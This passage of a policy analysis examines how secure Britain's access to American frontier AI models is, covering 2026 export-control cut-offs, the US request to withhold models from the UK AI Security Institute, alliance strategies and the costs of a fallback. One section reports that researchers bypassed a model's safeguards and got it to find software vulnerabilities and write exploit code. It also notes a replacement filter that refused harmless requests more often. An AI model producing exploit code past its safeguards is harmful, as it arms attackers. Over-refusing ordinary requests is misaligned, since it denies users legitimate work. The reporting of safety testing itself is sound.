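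Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and that the national accreditation service certify the firms that meet them. The proposal is sensible because it depends less on early access. A British bank or energy company that already uses an American model can let a testing firm examine its own system. The testing firm would lose that work only if the model became unavailable.

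### Is testing Britain's strongest asset in Washington?

The best evidence that AISI gives the UK power is its early access to Mythos, which apparently nobody else outside the United States had. Cavanaugh and Singer treat this access as a source of power for the UK. They aren't entirely disinterested, since Cavanaugh was a summer fellow at GovAI, a think tank that he and Camilleri list among the organisations around AISI. But AISI's published results show that it tested the model, even if others did too.

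Unlike DeepMind, AISI is under the British government's control. It can offer the US government a large technical staff and three years of comparable results. It can also offer an allied government's endorsement of findings about Chinese models, which other countries may then trust more than a purely American assessment.

However, Mythos is better evidence of AISI's value to Anthropic than of its value to the White House. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and access resumed only after 17 days. The suspension suggests that US officials did not think they needed British testing.

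Developers also have more and more alternatives to AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn of growing competition from other public bodies and American nonprofits. One of these nonprofits is METR, in California, which can give developers an outside opinion without involving a foreign government. AISI's own Trends Report uses METR's method for measuring the length of tasks. OpenAI gave METR's predecessor access to GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, eight months before AISI opened.

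Parliament could give AISI a legal right to test any frontier model sold in Britain. AISI would then keep its access even if a developer lost interest in cooperating, but a company under pressure from Washington might release its models in Britain later or not at all. Some companies might accept losing a market of Britain's size. A legal duty could also make developers less willing to share things that no law would require, such as unfinished models and details of their training.

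The AI Security Institute (AISI) can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. It planned to run its full set of cyber tests on Kimi K3 once Moonshot released the parameters, and the UK's Isambard-AI supercomputer has more than enough chips to run the model. The US government can't stop this work and has good reason to want the results, since it worries about the same Chinese models. But CAISI, AISI's US counterpart, can download them too, so AISI's results will be useful to the US government only if they are better than CAISI's or arrive sooner.

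## How secure is the UK's access to American frontier models?

No agreement between the two governments guarantees British access to American frontier models. Between June and October 2026, the US government restricted that access three times, twice for ordinary users and once for AISI. Each restriction lasted only weeks, and British customers could still use older models. But there is little evidence that British influence ended any of the restrictions, and the US government could restrict access again.

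### What the two governments have promised

In April 2024 the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding on AI testing. Under it, the two countries' new AI safety institutes would share what they learned about models' abilities and risks, run at least one joint test on a model that was already public, and look into exchanging staff. The memorandum made it easier for the institutes to work together on models they could both access, but it did not oblige any developer to give them access.

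The Tech Prosperity Deal, signed in September 2025 during Donald Trump's state visit, is an informal memorandum covering nuclear energy, quantum technology, joint AI research and shared AI standards (Kirkwood, 2026, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*). It also includes a promise to promote exports of data centres and AI models. This helps American companies sell their models but gives British buyers no right to receive them. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and other companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal, though OpenAI later abandoned its pledge.

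Like the 2024 memorandum, the deal recorded intentions and created no legal obligations. The governments also tied it to progress on a wider trade agreement, so a dispute about food or tax could hold up cooperation on AI. Within three months, in December 2025, the United States suspended the deal over British rules on American farm products, online safety law and digital taxes. By February 2026 the two sides were talking again but had not resolved their disagreements over digital taxes and online safety.

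The Digital Services Tax takes 2% of the revenue that search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies only to firms with more than £500 million of such revenue worldwide and more than £25 million from the UK, and most of those firms are American. Trump has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes. In August 2026 Burnham's government said it was willing to discuss the British tax, but it reportedly wanted to replace the tax with a global scheme rather than just scrap it.

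Kirkwood thinks online safety rules may annoy Washington even more. The Online Safety Act makes platforms responsible for tackling illegal content and protecting children, and a British government would find the Act harder to give up than a 2% tax.

Burnham announced the newest agreement at the United Nations on 22 September 2026, saying that the UK was "developing" an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical national infrastructure. He gave no further detail, according to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026). Such a partnership could sensibly include access to models that find software flaws before attackers do, but nothing Burnham said committed the United States to providing it.

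The UK came closest to having written preferential access through an American regulation rather than a bilateral agreement. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration placed export controls on the parameters of the most advanced closed models and gave preferential treatment to eighteen close allies, including the UK. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the Trump administration rescinded the rule that May without replacing it. Allies had no exemption when the US government next restricted a model.

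### The June cut-off

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had filters to block dangerous cyber work.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use either model. The rule applied to people in Britain, most British citizens working in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*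 (2026), the company called the order a misunderstanding and said that it did not follow a transparent or fair process.

The US government restored access in stages, starting with American organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". These were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). British companies doing the same work were therefore still excluded, even though British engineers at approved American companies could use the model.

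Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 was slower to return abroad. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the company was still coordinating with the US government to expand access to Glasswing partners in the US and abroad. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply them, so the government evidently kept some informal control.

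OpenAI accepted similar limits without an export-control order. On 26 June, at the US government's request, it released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners and told officials who the partners were. *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (informationmatters, 2026) reports that the restriction lasted twelve days, until the Commerce Department cleared the models for public release on 9 July. British customers had to wait for a decision in Washington, although no law had required OpenAI to ask for one.

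### How a letter can switch off a model

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department normally controls exports by publishing a list of goods and technologies that need a licence, often after consulting industry. With an is-informed letter, it can instead privately tell one company that a particular transaction needs a licence, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but had never used one so broadly.

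The letter to Anthropic cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Britain is not one of those countries, but the department applied the requirement to every foreign national anywhere. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds so widely.

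It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. When a lawyer in Manchester sends Fable 5 a question, Anthropic's computers send back an answer, but the lawyer never receives the model's parameters or source code. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country, but only if the technology is actually released.

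The department's record suggests that a model's answer to a question is not a release. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a 2016 rule excluded merely potential access to technology. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

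The government can counter that access can give away some of the technology, because a foreign company can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method known as distillation. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) suggests that some individual answers might also count as controlled technology, for example if they help someone build a cyber weapon. He considers the government's authority plausible. But treating answers as controlled technology fits restricting dangerous answers better than banning every foreign user, since most want help with ordinary work.

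An American company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which was probably too soon for a court to decide the main question.

These legal doubts do not protect the UK much. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied within hours, because a company that defies export controls risks severe penalties. A court case could outlast the restriction. If the courts ruled against the department, Congress could explicitly give it the power by passing the remote-access bill.

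### Why Washington acted

The letter expressed concern that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. The immediate trigger was a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

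David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said that the method could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that every older, weaker model it tested, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, foreign users could already get any dangerous capability the order denied them from Kimi K2.7.

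Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but it also changed its product. It trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon method in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. DW reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them.

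Politics may have played a part in the June order. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. At the time, the US government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities, but its request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that it was worried about more than one company.

No public explanation for the order involved anything Britain had done, and British testing did not prevent it. AISI had tested both models before release, and Anthropic listed it among the organisations that had together spent thousands of hours probing Fable 5's safeguards. None of the testers had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. One peer told the House of Lords that AISI had found narrower ways around the safeguards and that Anthropic had released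 the models anyway. The US government acted on a report from an American company, and no ally had a formal part in the decision.

### What British users lost

British customers lost access to Fable 5 for about eighteen days. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had to stop work halfway through a task, and that most customers had no contractual remedy. Companies usually plan for a supplier's computers to fail or for the supplier to go bankrupt, but few contracts covered a case like this one, in which the government forbade Anthropic to provide a service it was still able to provide.

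The damage was probably modest. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, which gave few organisations time to become dependent on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. An order covering models that British companies had used for a year would do far more harm.

Losing Mythos 5 mattered because some organisations were using it to find weaknesses in their own systems. Chatham House notes in *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) that the ban covered cyber defenders at international partners. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, and lost it within days of Anthropic's offer.

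British ministers could do little in public. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, a minister told the Lords on 16 June that the government was in touch with Washington and "monitoring the situation closely". Asked whether the United States would lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed the flaw, she said American export decisions were not for her to discuss. She also pointed to government funding for British AI companies and hardware, but this could not restore access to Fable 5 that month.

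One peer in the Lords disagreed that the order threatened Britain. He argued that the Americans had used the law they had to respond urgently to a security flaw, and that they had no hidden agenda. He pointed out that American companies had lost access too.

Chandler (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* that the UK and the EU were privately lobbying for exemptions, and cites reports that Washington would refuse Britain's request. Leaders at the G7 summit in France discussed a scheme to give trusted countries access to the most capable models, but RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* found that the summit produced nothing conclusive. In July the House of Commons technology committee concluded that Britain risked having its access to AI "cut off at the whim of its partners".

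### The September request

The next restriction affected AISI rather than ordinary users. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. The June restriction was a legal order, but this was a request.

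Anthropic had apparently already complied. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model and made it available only to a set of US organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access. It is less clear from the public record whether OpenAI complied, and the company declined to comment.

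The request also reportedly covered models that were already on sale. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. AISI can test a model that is on sale like any other customer, but too late to warn the developer before release. It may also have to work with safeguards that a cooperating developer would have switched off. AISI did not have even ordinary customer access to Mythos 5.1.

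A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted US systems to be secure before developers shared new models with partners. As further justification, the official said that "they're American companies" and that US policy had been to review every new frontier model first.

If a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software, the US government can reasonably want to fix its own systems before more people get the model. But AISI is a government laboratory that already handles dangerous capabilities, so letting it test a model at the same time as CAISI would add little risk. AISI could also find problems that the American testers missed.

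The official's claim about existing policy is harder to assess. AISI had tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release in June, but American agencies may have tested them first. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. RUSI points out that the order gave the US government access before any other trusted partner and used a classified threshold to decide which models it covered. As a result, AISI may not know in advance which models it will have to wait for.

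Anthropic's promises after the June dispute also favoured American testers. It offered designated US government partners earlier access to its models and safeguards, dedicated support staff and a significant allocation of compute. It did not promise AISI anything comparable. Anthropic had just lost its best products for more than two weeks, so it had good reason to accept the September request.

Burnham met Trump in New York on 22 September and announced the defence partnership that evening. Two days later the public learned that the US government was withholding models from the British body best placed to test them. The partnership evidently had not secured British access to new models.

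On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. According to a Reuters summary in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), developers could again share models with AISI before release. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately responded to Reuters. The reversal did not require developers to share their models.

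### How likely is another cut-off?

The restrictions differed in method and in who lost access:

| What Washington restricted | Dates in 2026 | Method | Who lost access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 June to 1 July | Export-control letter | Everyone |
| Claude Mythos 5 | From 12 June; selected US organisations regained it on 26 June | Export-control letter | All approved users |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July | Request to OpenAI | Everyone outside a small group of partners |
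| AISI's early access to new models | September until a reported reversal on 11 October | Request to OpenAI and Anthropic | AISI |

At least one restriction applied on 44 of the 121 days between 12 June and 11 October, counting the September request only from the day Politico reported it. The figure overstates the harm, because each restriction covered only the newest models or a single testing body. But it shows that restrictions had become a regular part of how Washington managed new releases.

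The US government clearly has the power to cut off an ally's access to American models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the withdrawal notice, which refers to the risks "now presented" by the two models. Under that wording, the government could still judge the risks differently later, and the law behind the June letter is still in force. It is harder to say whether the government would choose to cut Britain off again.

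The administration's conduct in 2026 suggests that it would. In June it made no exception for allies, and its first exceptions went to American organisations. In September it singled out AISI, the foreign institute with perhaps the strongest claim to early access. The administration has also used technology cooperation as leverage against Britain, suspending the Tech Prosperity Deal over tax and trade, issues unrelated to AI security. There is no public evidence that it has threatened to withhold models for the same purpose, but the December suspension is a more worrying precedent than the June order because it was aimed at British policy.

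Even a firm American promise of access might not reassure Britain. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI to GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. The comparison is useful, but a navigation system is easier to duplicate than frontier AI because, once it works, it does not have to become several times more powerful every year to remain worth using.

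The optimistic view is that these were short disruptions in a relationship that both sides value. AISI was one of a handful of organisations to test Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before release, and the US government dropped its September request less than three weeks after it became public. American companies also want British customers. Every cut-off gives foreign buyers another reason to choose Chinese open-weight models, a risk the US government has to take seriously if it wants the world to use American AI. RUSI notes that Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

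But the quick reversal in June is weak evidence that Washington values Britain, because other factors explain it better. Anthropic fixed the flaw, American customers had also lost the model, and a long ban could have damaged confidence in the whole American industry. Britain's lobbying does not seem to have produced even a temporary exemption.

The withdrawal of the September request in October is better evidence for the optimists, because the request had not harmed American users and AISI gained most from its withdrawal. British diplomacy may well have helped. However, the Trump administration was also becoming more willing to support AI safety measures. Two days before the Telegraph's report, the administration's AI task force had told developers to report security incidents. Nobody has published a reason for the change of policy towards AISI, and it could have been part of this shift.

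The next cut-off could also be easier to sustain. In June Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so the order hurt American businesses and gave them a reason to want it lifted. If developers build reliable nationality checks, Washington could block foreign users without disrupting Americans, which would greatly reduce the domestic pressure to restore access. The checks would also make it easier for Washington to exempt British users if it wanted to.

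The most likely risk over the next few years is therefore that the US government will impose further short restrictions on the newest models for its own security reasons, with little thought for Britain. A long, deliberate cut-off of the UK seems much less likely, because it would damage American companies and an important alliance. The optimistic view would be more convincing if the US government exempted British users or AISI from the first day of a new restriction, which it did not do in June or September.

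### What would a cut-off cost?

In August 2026 the Cabinet Office asked the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade for an urgent assessment of what would happen if British consumers and businesses lost access to frontier models. Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone’s Problem* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says the assessment would cover the economy and security and should take only weeks. By early December the government did not appear to have published a result. It may prefer to keep any estimate secret, since a precise figure would show other governments how much pressure they could put on Britain by threatening a cut-off.

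The cost of losing access depends mainly on how long the cut-off lasts, how many models it covers and how quickly users can switch to alternatives. British GDP is about $11 billion a day. Losing the newest models for eighteen days would cost about $200 million if it reduced output by 0.1%. Losing every American model for a year would cost about $40 billion, or 200 times as much, if it reduced output by 1%. These percentages are assumptions chosen to show the range, not forecasts.

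Substitutes could reduce the larger figure considerably. If British businesses switched to open-weight models after one month, and this removed nine-tenths of the loss from then on, the first month would cost about $3.3 billion and the other eleven about $3.7 billion, for a total of $7 billion. That is probably optimistic, because the UK would need enough chips to run those models for much of its economy, in data centres that an American order couldn't reach.

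If a cut-off let American businesses keep their models, British firms would fall behind competitors as well as lose time. Woodward and Rogoyski think falling behind may matter as much as the security risk for small, open economies that sell digital services. The June order caused relatively little of this harm because Americans had no access either for most of its duration.

The harm to security is harder to estimate in pounds. If access were cut off, attackers could keep using open-weight models while British defenders lost the best tools for finding flaws. For now, most successful attacks exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords, which organisations can fix without a frontier model. A cut-off would most harm organisations that had already fixed these failings and were relying on a model like Mythos to find flaws their staff had missed.

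## Which alliance strategy suits the UK's position?

The UK should keep buying American models and pay for a tested fallback, because that is the cheapest protection and needs nobody else's consent. Pooling capability with other middle powers could eventually give the UK more bargaining power, but so far governments have mostly signed statements of intent. On its own, the UK is poorly placed to become indispensable to the American AI industry, since its best assets are either replaceable or foreign-owned.

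In November 2026 the think tank IPPR divided opinion into two camps. One thinks the UK cannot compete and should accept dependence on the best terms it can get. The other wants interdependence, in which Britain spreads its reliance beyond the United States and builds technology that other countries rely on. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* gives middle powers four options: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. For the UK, the choice comes down to four strategies:

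- accept dependence on American models and negotiate the best terms
- become hard to replace within the American supply chain
- pool capability with other middle powers
- buy American but keep a tested fallback

A government can mix them, but they compete for money, electricity and ministers' time, and some would annoy Washington more than others.

### Accepting dependence

An aligned country commits fully to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access, better treatment, security and lower costs. According to Chatham House, such a country doesn't spend money on building a niche in the supply chain or forming coalitions to gain leverage, so it can spend that money on using AI. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. This is close to the British government's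 stated ambition to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country.

But nobody has offered Britain the guarantee. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) notes that Anthropic gave governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos. Less than two weeks later, the US government cut off all foreign access.

Many eager customers won't necessarily get better terms. Selling one more copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing, so software companies want every market they can get. But each answer from a frontier model uses scarce chips, and a developer that is short of them must choose whom to serve. In *Cut Off*, Leicht therefore expects foreign buyers to have less influence than they had over companies like Microsoft, and American firms to press for first claim on the supply.

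Access to American models will probably be tiered. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* predicts broad access to models below the frontier and increasingly selective access at the top, with different terms for different allies. Britain would probably do better than most allies because of its intelligence ties with the United States and AISI's work. But if it relied only on negotiation, it would have little to offer in a dispute except concessions on other matters, such as its digital tax.

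### Becoming hard to replace

Anton Leicht, a fellow at Carnegie, argued in *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, written in early 2025, that a middle power needs to contribute something that gives its ally a reason to keep sharing models. He prefers a division of labour in which the United States builds the models and its allies supply chip-making equipment, advanced factories and data centres.

His most concrete proposal, which he set out on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026, is to trade compute for access:

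1. A country offers an American developer a site, quick permits and reliable power for a large data centre. The developer or its cloud partners pay for the building and chips.
2. In return, the developer promises by contract to sell its models in that country on the same terms as in the United States.
3. The developer uses the data centre for inference, for which it is short of chips.
4. If it breaks the promise, the country can withdraw the power, and the developer is left with an expensive building it can't use.
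5. If Washington considers restricting foreign access, the developer has a financial reason to lobby for an exemption.

Leicht would prefer these contracts to be with companies rather than with the US government, which can reopen a technology deal over an unrelated dispute. He gives the example of American negotiators bringing food standards into the Tech Prosperity Deal.

Britain would struggle to keep its side of such a bargain. Leicht thinks a good offer would be a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years, while some British projects face a fifteen-year wait for the grid. OpenAI cited energy prices and copyright when it backed out of Stargate UK. At the electricity prices assumed earlier (8 cents a kilowatt-hour in the United States and three times that in Britain), matching the American price for one gigawatt would cost:

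- Electricity: 1 gigawatt × 8,760 hours = 8.76 terawatt-hours a year
- Subsidy: 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours × $0.16 = about $1.4 billion a year

That is about twice the Sovereign AI Unit's original fund, every year.

Even a perfect equal-access contract would also not have covered the disruptions that Britain has actually suffered. Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht, objected that developers would be powerless if Washington insisted on a restriction. Leicht replied that the loss of Fable 5 didn't break the principle of equal access, because Americans had lost it too. The same reasoning applies to the other restrictions of 2026, because none of them left a model on general sale in the United States but not in Britain.

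A contract guaranteeing equal access would help if Washington let American companies keep using a model for ordinary business but denied it to their British competitors. Leicht argues that security fears are unlikely to be severe in that case, since the government would be trusting the whole American market with the model. Developers might then lobby successfully against the restriction. The contract would need careful drafting, because commercial contracts often excuse a company from its obligations when its government forbids it to meet them.

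For restricted models like Mythos, Leicht proposes that allies agree security standards with the United States. Companies and agencies would qualify for access by protecting their systems well and passing checks on their ties to China. This suits Britain better than the data-centre bargain because it would cost much less and the National Cyber Security Centre could help firms to qualify.

The economist Cristina Caffarra thinks the whole approach concedes too much. *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) attacks Leicht's later argument that European industry should integrate with American frontier laboratories, which she expects to deepen American control. *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026) objects to the idea that Europe should make almost any concession to get the newest models, including energy and permit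 incentives for the big cloud companies.

Her objection to subsidies applies especially strongly to Britain, where matching American electricity prices would be expensive. Her warning about industry applies less directly, because the UK has fewer of the factories that American developers want as partners. Leicht sees this shortage of factories as a weakness. He names the UK as a possible example of a country at risk because its economy relies heavily on services, which AI agents may be able to take over.

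### Chokepoints and the British candidates

A chokepoint is an input that others need and can't quickly replace. It gives a government bargaining power only if that government can withhold it and withstand the consequences. The standard example is the machines made by the Dutch company ASML, which are the only ones that can print the most advanced chips. Every leading American AI company depends on chips made with those machines.

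South Korea is strong in high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, and Japan in chip-making equipment and materials. guywj reports in *The Future's Not Set* that Judith Dada, writing in *The Economist* after the June cut-off, extended this list to include energy in Canada and Norway, industrial data in Germany, and talent and security expertise in Britain. Each of these strengths is fragile alone, but together they might persuade Washington to guarantee access.

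Even ASML's position has limits. American export rules cover some foreign chip-making equipment that uses American technology, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out, so the Dutch government doesn't have sole control over ASML's exports. Using a chokepoint can also destroy it. When Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers (Bennett School, 2026).

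A chokepoint therefore works better as a standing reason for restraint than as a threat. Brookings advises middle powers against presenting their chokepoints as tools for applying pressure, which would invite a confrontation. Winter-Levy and his co-authors still consider chokepoints valuable in almost every future they examine. Chokepoints would matter most if AI advanced quickly and the best models stayed far ahead of cheap alternatives, because the United States would then have the motive and the means to restrict access.

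IPPR doubts that the UK could control a chokepoint alone, even after ambitious reform. The leading British candidates support that view:

| British candidate | Why others want it | Why Britain has little leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Arm's processor designs | Phones and many AI servers use them | SoftBank controls Arm, and rival designs exist |
| New inference chips | They could make models cheaper to run | They have yet to win a large share of the market |
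| Scientific AI | It could speed up work on drugs and materials | Alphabet owns DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs |
| AISI's testing | It has skilled staff and years of comparable results | CAISI and private evaluators can do similar work |
| AI researchers | Frontier developers compete to hire them | Ministers can't stop them working for American firms |

Arm comes closest. Companies license its designs for the processors in almost every smartphone and many servers, including the processors that work alongside Nvidia's AI chips in Isambard-AI. Arm is based in Cambridge, and British law gives the government some control over its exports. In 2022 Arm withheld its most powerful server designs from Chinese customers because it expected Britain and the United States to refuse export licences.

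Withholding Arm's designs from American companies would be much worse. Customers with existing licences could keep making many of their current chips while they switched to Intel, AMD or the open RISC-V standard. American customers also provide much of Arm's income, so the threat would damage Arm, one of Britain's most valuable technology companies, long before it stopped anyone from training a model.

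Inference chips have better long-term prospects, because no supplier has yet secured the market for new designs. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* recommends "pre-emptive shaping" for important technologies at this stage, which means acting before buyers settle on a supplier. The government's advance commitment to buy £150 million of novel chips fits that advice. If Fractile or OLIX became a main supplier to an American developer, Britain would gain bargaining power, provided it blocked any foreign takeover of the firm. Reaching that position will take years, and most young chip companies never do.

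### Pooling with other middle powers

IPPR concludes that the UK should manage its dependence on American models by working with middle powers that have substantial capability of their own. It argues that the UK and these partners could become indispensable together.

Pooling resources with other countries would let Britain exchange some of its strengths for a share in what it lacks. In the coalition Leicht describes in *The Moonshot*, Britain would contribute technical talent and state capacity, Japan and South Korea would contribute money and a place in the chip supply chain, and Australia, Canada and Norway would provide sites for compute. For example, AISI could test models for all the members while Norway supplied power.

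The Netherlands and South Korea have a less clear reason to join a coalition, because they could use their chokepoints to win access for themselves. By joining, they would risk American retaliation partly to help countries, such as Britain, that have no similar chokepoint. Washington could also draw any member away with a good private deal. A coalition would therefore need to give its members benefits they couldn't get from the United States.

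Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which middle powers would pool whatever needs scale, such as large training runs, compute, testing and some datasets. Each country would keep control of how it used the results. Governments would also promise to buy from one another's companies, which would give new suppliers income and useful data. Brookings would start with AI for hospitals, electricity grids, railways and similar systems, where buyers care about who controls a product as well as what it costs.

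The UK fits only part of this plan. It could be an excellent customer, because the NHS and other public bodies buy on a large scale. But the Brookings plan relies mainly on Japanese, South Korean and European manufacturing. Brookings estimates that a credible effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and admits that this is far more than the tens of billions that existing European and national schemes are likely to provide.

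Washington might also object. Brookings lists possible responses, including licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter rules for cloud customers and pressure through security relationships. Britain has signed the declaration of Pax Silica, the American-led programme for AI supply chains. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft letter in which the State Department warned that members could not also join "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a new Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could cover a coalition of allies. Reuters could not establish when or whether the State Department would send the letter.

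British ministers have tried to avoid that conflict. In April, Liz Kendall said Britain would work on AI security with middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). She added that nobody should see this as weakening a "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reported that by October other middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate, and it urged the UK to help.

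The most detailed agreement so far is with Norway. Kanishka Narayan and his Norwegian counterpart, Torgeir Micaelsen, signed it on 12 November, and the British government published the text as the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two countries will explore:

- secure commercial hosting for national computers and public-sector work
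- trials and purchases of new AI hardware from either country
- joint development and testing of military AI
- exchanges between AISI and AI Norway on testing and the risks of advanced models

The hosting proposal could be valuable because it would let British public bodies run open-weight models in Norway, which has plentiful hydroelectric power, instead of waiting in Britain's long queue for grid connections. The Norwegian sites would still need American chips, but once these were installed, the US government would find it harder to interrupt the service. So far Britain and Norway have only agreed to explore the idea, in a statement that creates no legal obligations and sets no budget or deadline.

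Cooperation with the European Union goes back further but has little to do with access to frontier models. Britain rejoined Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, in January 2024 and joined its supercomputing partnership, EuroHPC, later that year. Defence cooperation has been harder, and Britain's talks on joining SAFE, a €150 billion EU programme of loans for buying defence equipment, ended without a deal in November 2025. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* notes that Canada was the first country outside the EU to join SAFE. RUSI proposes a partnership between the UK and Canada to deploy AI faster, since both have good research but lack scale.

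Companies may merge faster than governments can form alliances. Fortune's *Cohere Aleph Alpha deal signals rise of AI middle powers* (2026) presents a deal between Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha as part of a counterweight to the United States and China. Britain has no comparable general-purpose model developer to bring to such a merger. Chatham House suggests that the Sovereign AI Unit instead back British, European and Commonwealth open-source developers that will work together on capabilities no single ally could afford. This could be a good use of a small fund, because Britain would get a usable model even if the wider coalition failed.

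### When a fallback is worth buying

A fallback is a second way to do essential work if an American model becomes unavailable. It could be an open-weight model running on computers in Britain, a contract with a supplier in another country, or a procedure that people can follow without AI. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend several layers of protection, including negotiated access, domestic inference, open-weight models, regional pooling and better basic cyber security. They warn that open-weight models are more capable and more exposed to politics than people assume.

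A fallback is worth buying if its expected annual saving is more than its annual cost. The expected saving is p × f × V, where p is the chance of a cut-off in a given year, V is the loss a cut-off would cause, and f is the share of that loss the fallback would prevent.

Suppose the government spends $200 million on secure computers that last four years, or $50 million a year before electricity and staff. That is within Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for national capacity to run open-weight models. At Isambard-AI's price per chip, $200 million would buy about 3,600 chips, enough to run about 90 copies of Kimi K3. These could serve hospitals, utilities and government departments but not the whole economy, so assume they prevent a tenth of the national loss.

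V comes from the earlier illustration, in which a year without any American model would cost $40 billion if it reduced GDP by 1%. If the chance of such a cut-off is 2% a year, the expected saving is 0.02 × 0.10 × $40 billion, or $80 million, so the fallback is worth buying. The figures for p, f and V in this table are all illustrative.

| Case | p | f | V | Expected saving a year | Worth $50 million? |
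|---|---|---|---|---|---|
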